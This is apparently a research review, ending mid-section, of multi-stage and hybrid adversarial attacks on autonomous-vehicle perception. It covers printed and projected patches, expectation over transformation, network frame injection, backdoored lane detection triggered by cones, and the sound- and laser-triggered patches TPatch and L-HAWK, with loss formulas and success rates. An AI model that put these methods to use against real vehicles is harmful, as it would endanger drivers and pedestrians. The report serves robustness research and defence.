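# Multi-Stage and Hybrid Physical-Digital Adversarial Attacks, and How They Drive Robustness Research

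## What makes an attack multi-stage or hybrid

An attack on a machine-learning system is multi-stage if a later step works only because an earlier step prepared for it. It is hybrid if the attacker acts both physically and digitally, for instance by tampering with the training data of a car's vision software and later placing an object on the road. Many attacks are both, but some are only one. The two ideas belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them.

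Simpler attacks still dominate research on attacking the perception of autonomous vehicles. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies in this field. Of these, 41 cover attacks on the raw input of a sensor, 7 cover attacks on the algorithms that process it, and 6 cover attacks on the merging of data from several sensors, with some studies in more than one group.

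### One image, from the scene to the brakes

A car with a camera approaching a stop sign illustrates where an attacker can act. Light from the sign passes through a lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements beneath a mosaic of colour filters. A readout circuit turns the measured light into numbers, row by row in many sensors. An image signal processor then works out full colour for each pixel, reduces noise, and scales or compresses the picture. A data link carries the result to the computer that runs the recognition software, though in some designs the link comes before the signal processor. A detection model on that computer outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into one object, and planning software decides whether to brake.

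An attacker can change the scene by putting stickers on a sign, projecting an image onto it or aiming a laser at a traffic light. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) maps 42 security papers onto the camera pipeline and separates these attacks from those on the sensor, which exploit how a camera measures light. Sound can disturb a movable lens, and attacker-controlled light can leave stripes across a picture because the sensor reads its rows one after another. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) models electromagnetic interference, which alters the captured image without changing the sensor's hardware or software.

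An attacker on the data link alters the sensor data directly. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) assumed an attacker who had already compromised one of a vehicle's computers. They inserted pictures of stop signs into a test car's video stream, and an object detector running on the altered frames marked a sign that was not there. Attackers can also target the tracker, which comes later in the pipeline. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe an attack that disturbs only scattered frames but causes long-lasting tracking failures. Researchers turned to prediction and planning later. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, found no studies of attacks on those components, while the 2026 review by Khan and colleagues includes a few that target trajectory prediction.

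Research coverage remains lopsided. Of the 42 papers that Kühr and colleagues mapped, 14 concern the physical world, 15 the sensor, 5 data preparation and 8 the application software. These counts reflect where researchers have looked and are no evidence that the middle of the pipeline is safe.

Each module in this pipeline depends on correct output from the one before it, so an error at the sensor can affect braking. The software at the end of the pipeline also affects the start, because it adjusts the camera's exposure and other settings. An attacker who had altered both this software and the scene could, in principle, change how the camera records the altered scene.

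### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In the classic digital version, the attacker starts from an image *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces a chosen wrong label *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change. Keeping it small makes the change invisible to people. A sticker on a stop sign can be conspicuous, but it has to stay within its own region and still work after a camera photographs it.

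A digital attack alters data, software or model parameters directly, while a physical attack alters objects, light, sound or other signals that a sensor then measures. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) draw the line at the camera, with physical attacks acting on objects before imaging and digital attacks acting on pixels after it. Attacks on the sensor itself are harder to classify. Khan and colleagues list laser and electromagnetic interference separately from "physical-world" manipulation, whereas the 2022 *SoK* treats both as branches of the physical layer. The *SoK* classification suits hybrid attacks better because it groups attacks by what the attacker needs access to. Someone who disrupts a car's sensor with radio waves needs equipment near the car but no access to its software.

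That difference in access explains why physical attacks attract so much work. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that digital attacks assume the attacker can modify the model's input, which is difficult in the real world, but that they are still the basis for physical attacks.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists three goals for attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts: disrupting a service, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. For generative AI it adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the protections a developer has built into a model. NIST also distinguishes attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture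 and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can also use a substitute model to compute an adversarial example that may work on the target.

Access differs from knowledge. An attacker may know every parameter of a published model but be unable to reach the copy inside a particular car. Access also determines when the attack happens. Evasion changes the input to a finished model at run time, while poisoning corrupts the model during training, through its data or parameters.

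One system can face several threat models. In *FRAME*, a risk assessment method by Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), the system's owner completes a questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. A multi-stage attack must be further divided by stage, because each stage requires its own knowledge and access, and the attacker must meet all of these requirements. For example, an attack that needs both altered training data and a sticker placed near a vehicle may be impossible for an employee who can only reach the data or a passer-by who can only place the sticker.

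### Three meanings of "physical-digital"

Authors use "physical-digital" and related terms for quite different things. Often they mean a pattern that is computed digitally, then printed and placed in the scene. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) calls this "digital learning-physical application" and describes it as current practice. In the paper's tests, the patch lost much of its effect when printed. Across five objects and two detectors, with the camera half a metre away, average detection confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image file and 0.90 with it printed and stuck on the object.

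*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides physical attacks such as adversarial stickers into three "stages": generating the pattern, turning it into a physical object, and evaluating it with a camera or another sensor. These are steps in making and testing one attack. A step counts as a stage only if it acts on the target system or its surroundings. Generating the pattern happens on the attacker's own machine and changes nothing in the target, so the finished sticker is a single-stage physical attack.

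An attack that combines a physical and a digital action against the same target is a hybrid attack, as defined at the start, and is the main subject of this report.

In face recognition, "physical-digital" describes a defence meant to detect both presentation attacks and faces forged or altered digitally. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a physical fake, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Each attempt may be entirely physical or entirely digital.

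Hybrid attacks are hard to understand without understanding physical and digital attacks first. The physical half of a hybrid attack is often a pattern that the attacker computed digitally, so the loss of effectiveness that Biton and colleagues measured can weaken that half too. Defenders can use detectors for both physical and digital attacks, but a detector that recognises masks and forged video separately may never have been trained or tested on an attempt that combines a physical and a digital action.

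### When the stages happen and how they relate

An attacker can act during training, at installation, or at run time, while the system is making decisions. Installation here means leaving something in place, such as a device by the road or a foothold in a vehicle's computer. Knowing when each stage happens is not enough to tell how the stages depend on each other.

Sometimes one stage gives the attacker a position from which to carry out another. In Peri and Wool's attack, the attacker cannot insert the false images without a foothold in the vehicle's network. In other cases, a stage activates something that is already complete but dormant. One example is a patch that stays harmless until a signal activates it. Another is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a model and that appears only when its trigger is present. A backdoor always requires access at two separate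 times. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though it adds that an attacker can also plant one through the source code.

Stages can also act at the same time, with one hiding the other. A well-known example from outside machine learning is the Stuxnet malware. According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, Stuxnet altered the speed of centrifuges while feeding their operators falsified sensor data. Either action could have run without the other, but the false data kept the operators from noticing the change in speed.

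| Attack | Steps against the target | Relation | Multi-stage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch (Biton and colleagues) | Sticker on an object | Single step | No | No |
| False images on a car's network (Peri and Wool) | Foothold in a vehicle computer, then false frames on the data link | Prepares | Yes | No |
| Backdoor in lane detection, using traffic cones (in the review by Khan and colleagues) | Poisoned training data, then cones on the road | Activates | Yes | Yes |
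| Stuxnet (*Systemization of Knowledge*) | Altered centrifuge speeds, with falsified readings at the same time | Act together | Not through these two actions | Yes |

### What a chain costs and what it buys

Every added stage is another chance to fail. Suppose an attack has stages A, B and C. The attacker completes A in 0.9 of attempts, B in 0.8 of the attempts in which A worked, and C in 0.7 of the attempts in which A and B both worked. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

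P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 get past A, 720 also get past B, and 504 reach the goal. The attack fails about half the time, even though no single stage fails more than 30% of the time.

The multiplication is valid only because the probabilities are conditional. If three research groups each tested one stage separately and measured success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. It is 0.4 if the failures never coincide, because the failure rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then add up to 0.6. It is 0.7 if the first two stages fail only when the third does, as might happen when bright sunlight disrupts all three. Testing the stages separately therefore cannot replace testing the whole chain.

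An attacker can improve his chances by repeating the full chain. The probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is about 0.75. But if he gets only one try at A, say because the developer collects the training data once, the overall probability of success can't exceed 0.9, however many times he retries the later stages.

An attacker might accept these odds to make the attack more selective and easier to conceal. A sticker on a stop sign can mislead any passing car with a susceptible model, including cars whose drivers will report it, whereas an attack activated by a trigger can single out one vehicle at one moment. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger, and a row of traffic cones does not look suspicious to a passer-by.

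An extra stage may also get the attack past a cross-check between sensors. Many vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. In one common design, as Khan and colleagues describe it, the software matches a box from the camera with a box from the LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) only if the two overlap by more than a set threshold. A false object that appears only in the camera image has no matching LiDAR box, so the attacker has to deceive both sensors in a coordinated way. But Peri and Wool argue that many driver-assistance systems, for safety, respond to a confident detection from even a single sensor. An attacker who wants such a car to stop needs to deceive only one sensor, while one who wants to hide an obstacle must deceive both, because a detection from either is enough to make the car brake.

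The product that makes success harder for the attacker also helps the defender, because cutting any factor to a tenth, or to zero, does the same to the whole. The defender can therefore choose whichever necessary stage is easiest to block, such as the supply of training data, the vehicle's network or the trigger in the scene. A stage is necessary only if the attacker has no substitute for it, so securing the network does nothing against an attacker who can get the same result with a sticker.

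Peri and Wool propose a defence that targets the last stage of the attack and does not address the foothold. It randomly changes the width of every camera frame, so that an inserted picture of the wrong width comes out distorted and the software fails to recognise the sign. The best attack against it produced a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a success probability of 0.2%, while stopping a vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds. That probability applies only if the attacker is already inside the vehicle's network but cannot access the channel on which the software sends the camera its settings. An attacker who could read that channel might learn each width in advance, so the defence is best understood as adding one more stage to the attack.

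## Carrying a digitally computed attack into the physical world

Most physical attacks start as an image file. Printing and photographing the image change the pixels the attacker computed, which can undo the attack, as happened with the stickers of Biton and colleagues described above. This loss of effectiveness is called the digital-to-physical gap.

### What printing and photographing change

Printing causes some of the damage to a patch, because a printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show. Biton and colleagues compared digital patches with photographs of the printed stickers. Even though the stickers came from an industrial printer, 99.34% of the pixels differed, counting even the slightest changes.

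Viewing conditions then distort the pattern further. At a greater distance, it covers fewer of the camera's pixels, so neighbouring printed dots merge into one value. An oblique angle squeezes it, shadows and lamps change its brightness, and poor focus or movement blurs it. The camera also adds noise. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and on average 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The camera's image signal processor can then remove the fine variations that many digital attacks depend on.

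In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered images so that a classifier would mislabel them, printed them, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs back to the classifier. They computed the alterations in three ways. The "fast" method takes one large step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier considered least probable. To measure how often printing and photographing undid the attack, they took the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, and calculated the share that it labelled correctly again in the photograph. They called this share the destruction rate.

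The table gives their results for randomly chosen images, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | Correct labels on the altered files | Correct labels on photographs of the prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The most effective method on digital images became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. Keeping only images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence did not help these methods either, and the destruction rate of the least-likely class method rose to 87.5%.

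They also simulated individual distortions on 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

The experiment showed that some alterations survive being printed and photographed. But the conditions were mild. The photographs were taken in normal indoor light with the camera pointing almost straight at the page, and printed markers let software crop and straighten each image. The classifier also mislabelled about 20% of the photographs of unaltered images in the fast method's batch, so the attack does not account for all the errors on altered prints. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment, printing destroyed the purely digital alterations and the classifier labelled the photographs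 correctly. Survival with one printer and phone is therefore weak evidence of survival with another.

### Expectation over transformation

In 2017 Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, according to the short history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by including those changes in the computation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions:

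minimise E[ −log *P*(*t* | *v*(*x*′)) + *λ* · *d*(*v*(*x*′), *v*(*x*)) ] over *x*′, with *v* drawn from *V*

Here *x* is the original image or surface texture, and *x*′ is the altered one. Each *v* is one viewing condition, such as a tilted camera in dim light, and *v*(*x*′) is the picture the model receives under that condition. *V* is the probability distribution over viewing conditions, and E is the average over that distribution. *P*(*t* | *v*(*x*′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label *t*, so the first term is small when that probability is high. The distance *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same condition, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts.

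An attacker designing a patch may not care how different it looks from the surface beneath, but he does need colours that a printer can reproduce and shapes that a camera can resolve. He can add a penalty for each:

minimise E[*A*(*p*, *v*)] + *α* · *C*(*p*) + *β* · *S*(*p*) over *p*, with *v* drawn from *V*

Here *p* is the patch and *A* is the attack loss, such as the detector's confidence in an object the attacker wants to hide. *C* penalises unprintable colours, *S* penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and *α* and *β* are their weights. Patches that need a signal to activate them require extra loss terms, which the next section explains.

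A simple colour penalty takes each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour and adds up the distances:

*C*(*p*) = Σ min |*p*(*i*, *j*) − *c*|, with *c* ranging over the printable colours

Here *p*(*i*, *j*) is the colour of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. Sharif and colleagues had already used a map of the printer's colours in 2016 to print eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as another random viewing condition, because their 3D printer's errors varied from print to print.

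The usual smoothness penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write it as

*S*(*p*) = Σ ( |*p*(*i*, *j*+1) − *p*(*i*, *j*)| + |*p*(*i*+1, *j*) − *p*(*i*, *j*)| )

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. If a distant camera averages the pixels in pairs, the first row becomes a uniform grey of 0.5, while the second becomes 0, 1 and keeps its contrast.

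Zhu and colleagues tested their attack with and without this term on three detectors. They measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Removing the term raised the score from 29.3 to 37.8 on one detector and from 23.6 to 25.0 on another, but left the third almost unchanged. They say the noisier patches also do worse in the physical world, but these scores come from image files.

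Suppose that at one optimisation step a pixel of the patch has the value 0.50, and the software samples three viewing conditions: frontal, tilted and dim. For each condition it calculates a gradient, the rate at which the attack loss changes as the pixel's value rises. The gradients are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The weighted smoothness penalty adds 0.1 to this gradient and the weighted colour penalty subtracts 0.05, giving a total of 0.35. With a step size of 0.1, the pixel moves against the gradient to 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.465, although the tilted view alone would have raised its value. The software does this for every pixel at once, clips any value outside the valid range, samples new conditions and repeats.

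### Simulated viewing conditions

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 flat images, with random changes of size, rotation, position, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of the simulated views. For solid objects, the software renders each view from a textured 3D model. In a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the software can calculate how every part of the texture affects the loss. Across 200 simulated objects, the classifier gave the attacker's label in an average of 83.4% of views.

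They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. These results were much stronger evidence than a frontal photograph of a page, but they covered only two objects and one classifier, whose parameters the attackers knew.

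Making an attack work across a wider range of simulated conditions generally requires a more visible alteration, and the attack is still not guaranteed to work outside that range. Even within the range, an attack with a high average success rate can fail from some views, which matters if the attacker needs it to work as a car approaches from one particular direction.

Photographs can replace part of the simulation. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked road signs this way in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Wei and colleagues note that the method captures real physical variation directly. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier output the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Athalye and colleagues object that this approach needs many photographs of each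 object and does not extend easily to three dimensions.

The 84.8% also applies to a classifier, which only has to name a sign, while a detector must first find it in the whole picture. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that Lu and colleagues found leading detectors of the time unaffected by these stickers, but the original group extended its method to detectors in 2018. The figure is also a share of frames, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed over a whole drive. Consecutive frames resemble one another, and the errors may all come at a distance where the car would not yet react. Tests on commercial vehicles, discussed later, address that question more directly.

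Simulations have since become more detailed. *AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) models clothing in three dimensions, with folds and realistic lighting, because attacks that succeed in simple digital simulations do not necessarily work in the real world. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to fill in the background when simulating a different camera position. The paper describes simple flips and rescaling as only a rough simulation, and 3D driving simulators as effective but laborious.

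### A mapping learned from photographs

An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the distortions instead of listing them. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) used an image-to-image translation network, which takes a digital image and predicts how it will look after being printed and photographed. The attacker places this network between the pattern and the target model and calculates gradients through both, so each update to the pattern accounts for the predicted colours and blur.

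Jan and colleagues took more than 3,000 photographs by hand for their physical experiments and report that their method outperformed earlier ones by a large margin. Unlike EOT, it doesn't require anyone to guess the size of each distortion or how distortions affect one another. But the network can learn only from the photographs it gets, so a different printer, camera or kind of light may require new ones, and a network trained on flat prints has no examples of cloth folding or of a sign seen from the side.

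### A real projector and camera in the loop

PAPLA, a system by Biton and colleagues, projects a patch onto the object, photographs the result, updates the patch and projects it again. Using a projector makes this practical because nobody has to print each version. The real surface, lens and lighting affect every update, so the attacker does not have to predict the distortions or transfer the finished patch from a simulated scene to a real one.

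*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* applies a similar idea to prints. Its method computes the loss from the classifier's response to a photograph of the print, then calculates the update as if printing and photographing had not changed the image. In many cases, the resulting alterations reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs to zero, though they worked poorly in the original files.

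In the laboratory, PAPLA outperformed printed patches. With a single-lens camera, a detector's confidence in a stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and 0 with PAPLA. Its confidence in a 33 cm model car was 0.96 with the patch and 0.16 with PAPLA. Using a two-lens camera and taking the higher of the two scores raised confidence in the car under PAPLA to 0.59. Outdoors, against another detector, PAPLA reduced confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0 and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39.

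This comparison changes two things, because the stickers were computed digitally and printed, while PAPLA's patches were optimised on the object and projected. Projecting the digitally computed patches too would have separated the effect of optimising on the object from that of the bright light. The light made projected patches change the recorded scene about four times as much as printed ones, by one standard measure.

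Biton and colleagues also tested 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle on the model car. The attack reduced the detector's confidence by a median of 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at one and a half metres. But beyond that distance the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where detection was already close to failing. The median reduction was about 45% from directly in front and no more than 11% from 20 degrees to either side. Room light made no significant difference between 100 and 400 lux, but daylight is usually far brighter.

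The attacker also needs a clear line of sight and a stationary object with a suitable surface, so PAPLA cannot follow a moving car or cover a bicycle. The projected patch may also attract attention. PAPLA suits a single parked car or sign, whereas a printed EOT pattern can work in many places without equipment left beside it.

### A general pattern adapted to one scene

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents *AdvRoad*, a method for making posters that resemble the road surface but cause a camera-based 3D detector to detect a vehicle that is not there. The method adjusts a general pattern to a particular place. Both design steps happen on the attacker's computer, so the finished poster is still a single-stage physical attack as defined earlier.

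In the first step, Wang and colleagues trained a generator, a neural network *G* that turns a list of random numbers *n* into a poster *G*(*n*). A second network, trained on more than 2,000 drone images of road surface, checked whether each poster looked like real road. The researchers also drew the posters into street scenes at random positions and ran the detector on them. They adjusted the generator until its posters both resembled road and caused false detections. This step uses EOT again, varying the scene and the poster's position.

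The second step leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the best poster for one scene *x*. Each round replaces *n* with

*n* − *s* · ∇*J*(*F*(*R*(*x*, *G*(*n*), *v*)), *y*\*)

The function *R* draws the poster into the scene at position *v*, and *F* is the detector. *J* measures how far the detector's output is from the false vehicle *y*\* the attacker wants. The gradient ∇ gives the effect of each number in *n* on *J*, and *s* is the step size. The method changes only *n* and keeps it close to its starting value, so the poster still looks like road.

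Wang and colleagues counted a success when the detector reported a vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre. On one detector, the first step alone succeeded in 23.4% of digital trials. The second step alone, with a generator trained only to imitate road, succeeded in 26.7%. The two steps together succeeded in 62.6%, but with posters tailored to the test scenes. A flat photograph of a real vehicle succeeded in 30.4% without any optimisation, so part of the weakness is that the detector reports pictures of vehicles as real ones. An earlier poster whose pixels the attackers could choose freely reached 91%, but it looked nothing like a road.

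For the physical test, the researchers trained a detector for their own camera, trained a generator against it, and printed one selected poster on banner fabric. The poster succeeded in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). When it was wrinkled, the rate was 40.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with the digital 62.6%, because the detector and scenes were different, and they do not show how much the second step contributes outdoors. Wang and colleagues also note that driving software is likely to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. A 49.4% success rate could come from a false vehicle that stays in view for seconds or from one that flickers too briefly to make the car brake.

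## Patches that stay harmless until a signal activates them

An ordinary adversarial patch misleads every passing car with susceptible software, so drivers may report it, and a test car with a patch detector may find it before the intended victim arrives. A triggered patch reduces this risk. The attacker first puts up a pattern that recognition software handles normally. When the chosen vehicle approaches, the attacker distorts its camera's picture by signal injection, which means using sound, light or electromagnetic waves to change what a sensor reports. The pattern misleads the model only when the picture is distorted in this way.

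In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first such patch, which is triggered by sound. In their example, three cars pass a roadside poster. The first and third drive on, but the attacker directs sound at the second, which detects a stop sign that does not exist and brakes hard enough to cause a collision. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the sound with a laser, which works from much farther away.

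In their digital tests, both groups count a trial as a success only if the same patched image *x*′ meets two conditions:

*F*(*x*′ with trigger) = the attacker's chosen output, and *F*(*x*′ without trigger) = the normal output

Here *F* is the recognition model. Under the definitions given earlier, these attacks are multi-stage because the interference works only if the patch is already in place, but they are not hybrid because both steps are physical.

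### How sound blurs one camera's picture

Many cameras compensate for shaking by measuring their rotation with a small motion sensor and moving their optics to cancel it. Ultrasound at the sensor's resonant frequency produces false rotation readings. The camera moves its optics in response during the exposure, which blurs the picture.

Zhu and colleagues model the blurred picture as the average of many shifted copies of the sharp one:

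blurred(*i*, *j*) = (1/*N*) Σ sharp(*i* + *A* cos *ψ* · sin(2π*k*/*N*), *j* + *A* sin *ψ* · sin(2π*k*/*N*)), with *k* from 1 to *N*

*N* is the number of copies, *A* is the strength of the blur in pixels, and *ψ* is its direction. The calculation uses light intensities, which differ from the stored pixel values. With a strength of 8 pixels and a direction of 45°, the picture moves up to about 5.7 pixels either way along each axis.

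An attacker cannot choose the blur freely, because two axes of the motion sensor resonate at the same frequency and so respond together. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured the blur before designing the patch. They directed sound at a camera of the same model as the target's, compared sharp and blurred pictures, and calculated the strength and direction of the blur that the sound could produce. Then they computed a patch that this blur activates.

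### The terms of TPatch's objective

The patch *p* is the solution of

minimise E[*L*₊(*p*) + *λ* · *L*₋(*p*)] + *β* · *S*(*p*) + *γ* · *H*(*p*) over *p*

E averages over street images, patch positions and random changes of size, rotation and colour, as in expectation over transformation. *L*₊ is the positive-trigger loss, which is small when the attack works under the intended blur. *L*₋ is the negative-trigger loss, which is small when the model behaves normally without that blur. *S* is the smoothness penalty described earlier, *H* measures how poorly the patch is camouflaged, and *λ*, *β* and *γ* are weights.

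To hide a stop sign, Zhu and colleagues use the detector's score *q* for the sign, which combines its confidence that an object is present with its confidence in the label:

*L*₊ = −log(1 − *q* with blur)

*L*₋ = −log(*q* without blur) + a penalty for a misplaced box

Suppose *λ* is 1 and the box is in the right place. A patch that lets the detector score the sign at 0.9 in a sharp picture and 0.1 in a blurred one has a loss of 0.105 + 0.105, or about 0.21. An ordinary adversarial patch that holds the score at 0.1 in both pictures has a loss of 0.105 + 2.303, or about 2.41. A harmless sticker that leaves the score at 0.9 in both has the same loss as the ordinary patch, so the optimisation penalises both equally.

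To create a false object, the attacker reverses the two formulas, so that the detector should report the object only under blur. For altering, which makes a classifier mistake one object for another, *L*₊ is −log *P* and *L*₋ is −log(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of the attacker's chosen label.

A moving car also shakes its camera, so a patch that stayed dormant only in sharp pictures would often activate by accident. Zhu and colleagues therefore add more negative triggers, including mild blur from normal driving. Any mild blur that activates the patch then increases *L*₋. They also use several positive triggers, so the patch still works when the real blur differs slightly from the predicted blur.

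In simulation, a blur of strength 18 activated the patch in 54%, 97% and 87% of trials at directions of 15°, 45° and 75°, but never at 105°, 135° or 165°. At half that strength, the rate was at most 10% in any direction. Blurs meant to leave the patch dormant activated it in 1% of trials on average. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the blur that spreads outwards from the centre of the picture as a car drives forward. This blur never activated the patch at the level they had measured at 40–60 km/h in poor light, but did so in 5.2% of trials at a level corresponding to 200–300 km/h. Loud music, road noise and car horns next to the camera had no effect on the pictures, because their frequencies are too low to disturb the motion sensor.

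The camouflage term makes the patch resemble a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character. Comparing the two pixel by pixel gave blurry outlines, so Zhu and colleagues compared the features that a trained neural network extracts from each. This preserves the picture's shapes while letting the optimisation vary colour and texture more freely.

### Tests of TPatch

In the simulations, Zhu and colleagues pasted patches into driving photographs and ran three detectors on the edited images. Two were versions of YOLO, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and the third was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them. On average, hiding attacks succeeded 88.4% of the time and creating attacks 91.9%. Altering attacks succeeded in 85.7% of trials across eight image classifiers, but success varied greatly with the target label. On one classifier, patches aimed at "traffic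 light" succeeded more than 99% of the time, while patches aimed at "trolleybus" succeeded only 0.04% of the time.

For the road tests, the researchers mounted a phone on the front of a small autonomous vehicle and drove it at 5 km/h towards a patch on closed roads. Each run began about 15 metres from the patch, ended 1 or 2 metres from it, and produced about 300 frames, which they later fed to the detectors. In the main tests the sound source was 5 cm from the phone. They suggest an attacker might leave a device there during maintenance. They reported the highest success rate in any 150 consecutive frames, or about five seconds.

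By this measure, the patches hid a real stop sign in 100% of frames and created a false one in 86.4%, averaged over three detectors, each tested against a patch designed for it. The rates for creating a false sign were 64.0% on Faster R-CNN and 95.3% and 100% on the two versions of YOLO. All these rates are maxima, so an attack that worked throughout the first half of a run and failed throughout the second would score 100%.

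Zhu and colleagues also tested each half of the attack separately. Sound alone hid an unpatched stop sign in 3.3% of frames. Without sound, at speeds up to 15 km/h, patches meant to hide an object misled the detectors in an average of 0.6% of frames, and patches meant to make a false one appear did so in an average of 1.1%. These comparisons are strong evidence that the combination of sound and patch causes the failures.

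The attack also works with the sound source outside the vehicle. With the source in a following car about a metre away, the patches hid the sign in 96.0% of frames and created a false one in 86.7%. With the source at the roadside, the rates were 93.3% and 91.3%. But sound weakens quickly with distance. Over the best 50 frames, the success rate for creating a sign fell from 98% at 5 metres to 74% at 6 metres and 48% at 7 metres. A roadside attacker must also correct for the change in pitch as the car approaches. The researchers drove at a constant speed to simulate an attacker who had measured the car's speed, so they did not test this correction on a car that brakes or accelerates.

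The physical tests of the altering attack, which changes the label a classifier assigns, took place only indoors. Three classifiers recognised a computer mouse beside the patch until the sound came on, then labelled the scene a traffic light in all of the best 150 frames.

Both test cameras were phones with image stabilisation. The sound works by disturbing the motion sensor used for stabilisation, so it would not affect a camera that does not use one for this purpose.

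### A laser trigger for longer distances

Many vehicle cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image sensor row by row. A laser aimed at the camera and flashed in step with the shutter reaches only some of the rows, leaving a coloured stripe across the picture. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes an earlier attack that used such stripes, without a patch, to make software mistake red traffic lights for green and green for red. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier stripe attacks either blocked detections at random or disrupted only traffic-light recognition. Adding a patch gives the attacker a much wider choice of false results.

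For TPatch, the attacker fixes the blur and then computes a patch for it. This works poorly with a laser, because the brightness of the stripe depends on the laser's power, its distance and angle, and the daylight. A stripe that is too faint or too bright fails to activate the patch properly. L-HAWK therefore optimises both:

minimise E[*L*(*x*, *p*, *u* + *η*)] over *p* and *u*

Here *x* is a street image, *p* is the patch, *u* is the stripe, and *η* is the noise from laser light scattering inside the lens. The loss *L* contains the same kinds of terms as TPatch's objective, plus the penalty for unprintable colours.

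Optimizing the patch and stripe together is difficult, so the software alternates between them. It picks a stripe from a collection simulated for different conditions, improves the patch with that stripe fixed, and then improves the stripe with the new patch fixed. Before the next round, it builds a new collection around the conditions it has just found. For example, if the best distance was 30 metres, the next round covers 25 to 35 metres. Liu and colleagues report that widening the conditions in this way raised average success in digital tests from 59.4% to 94.4%.

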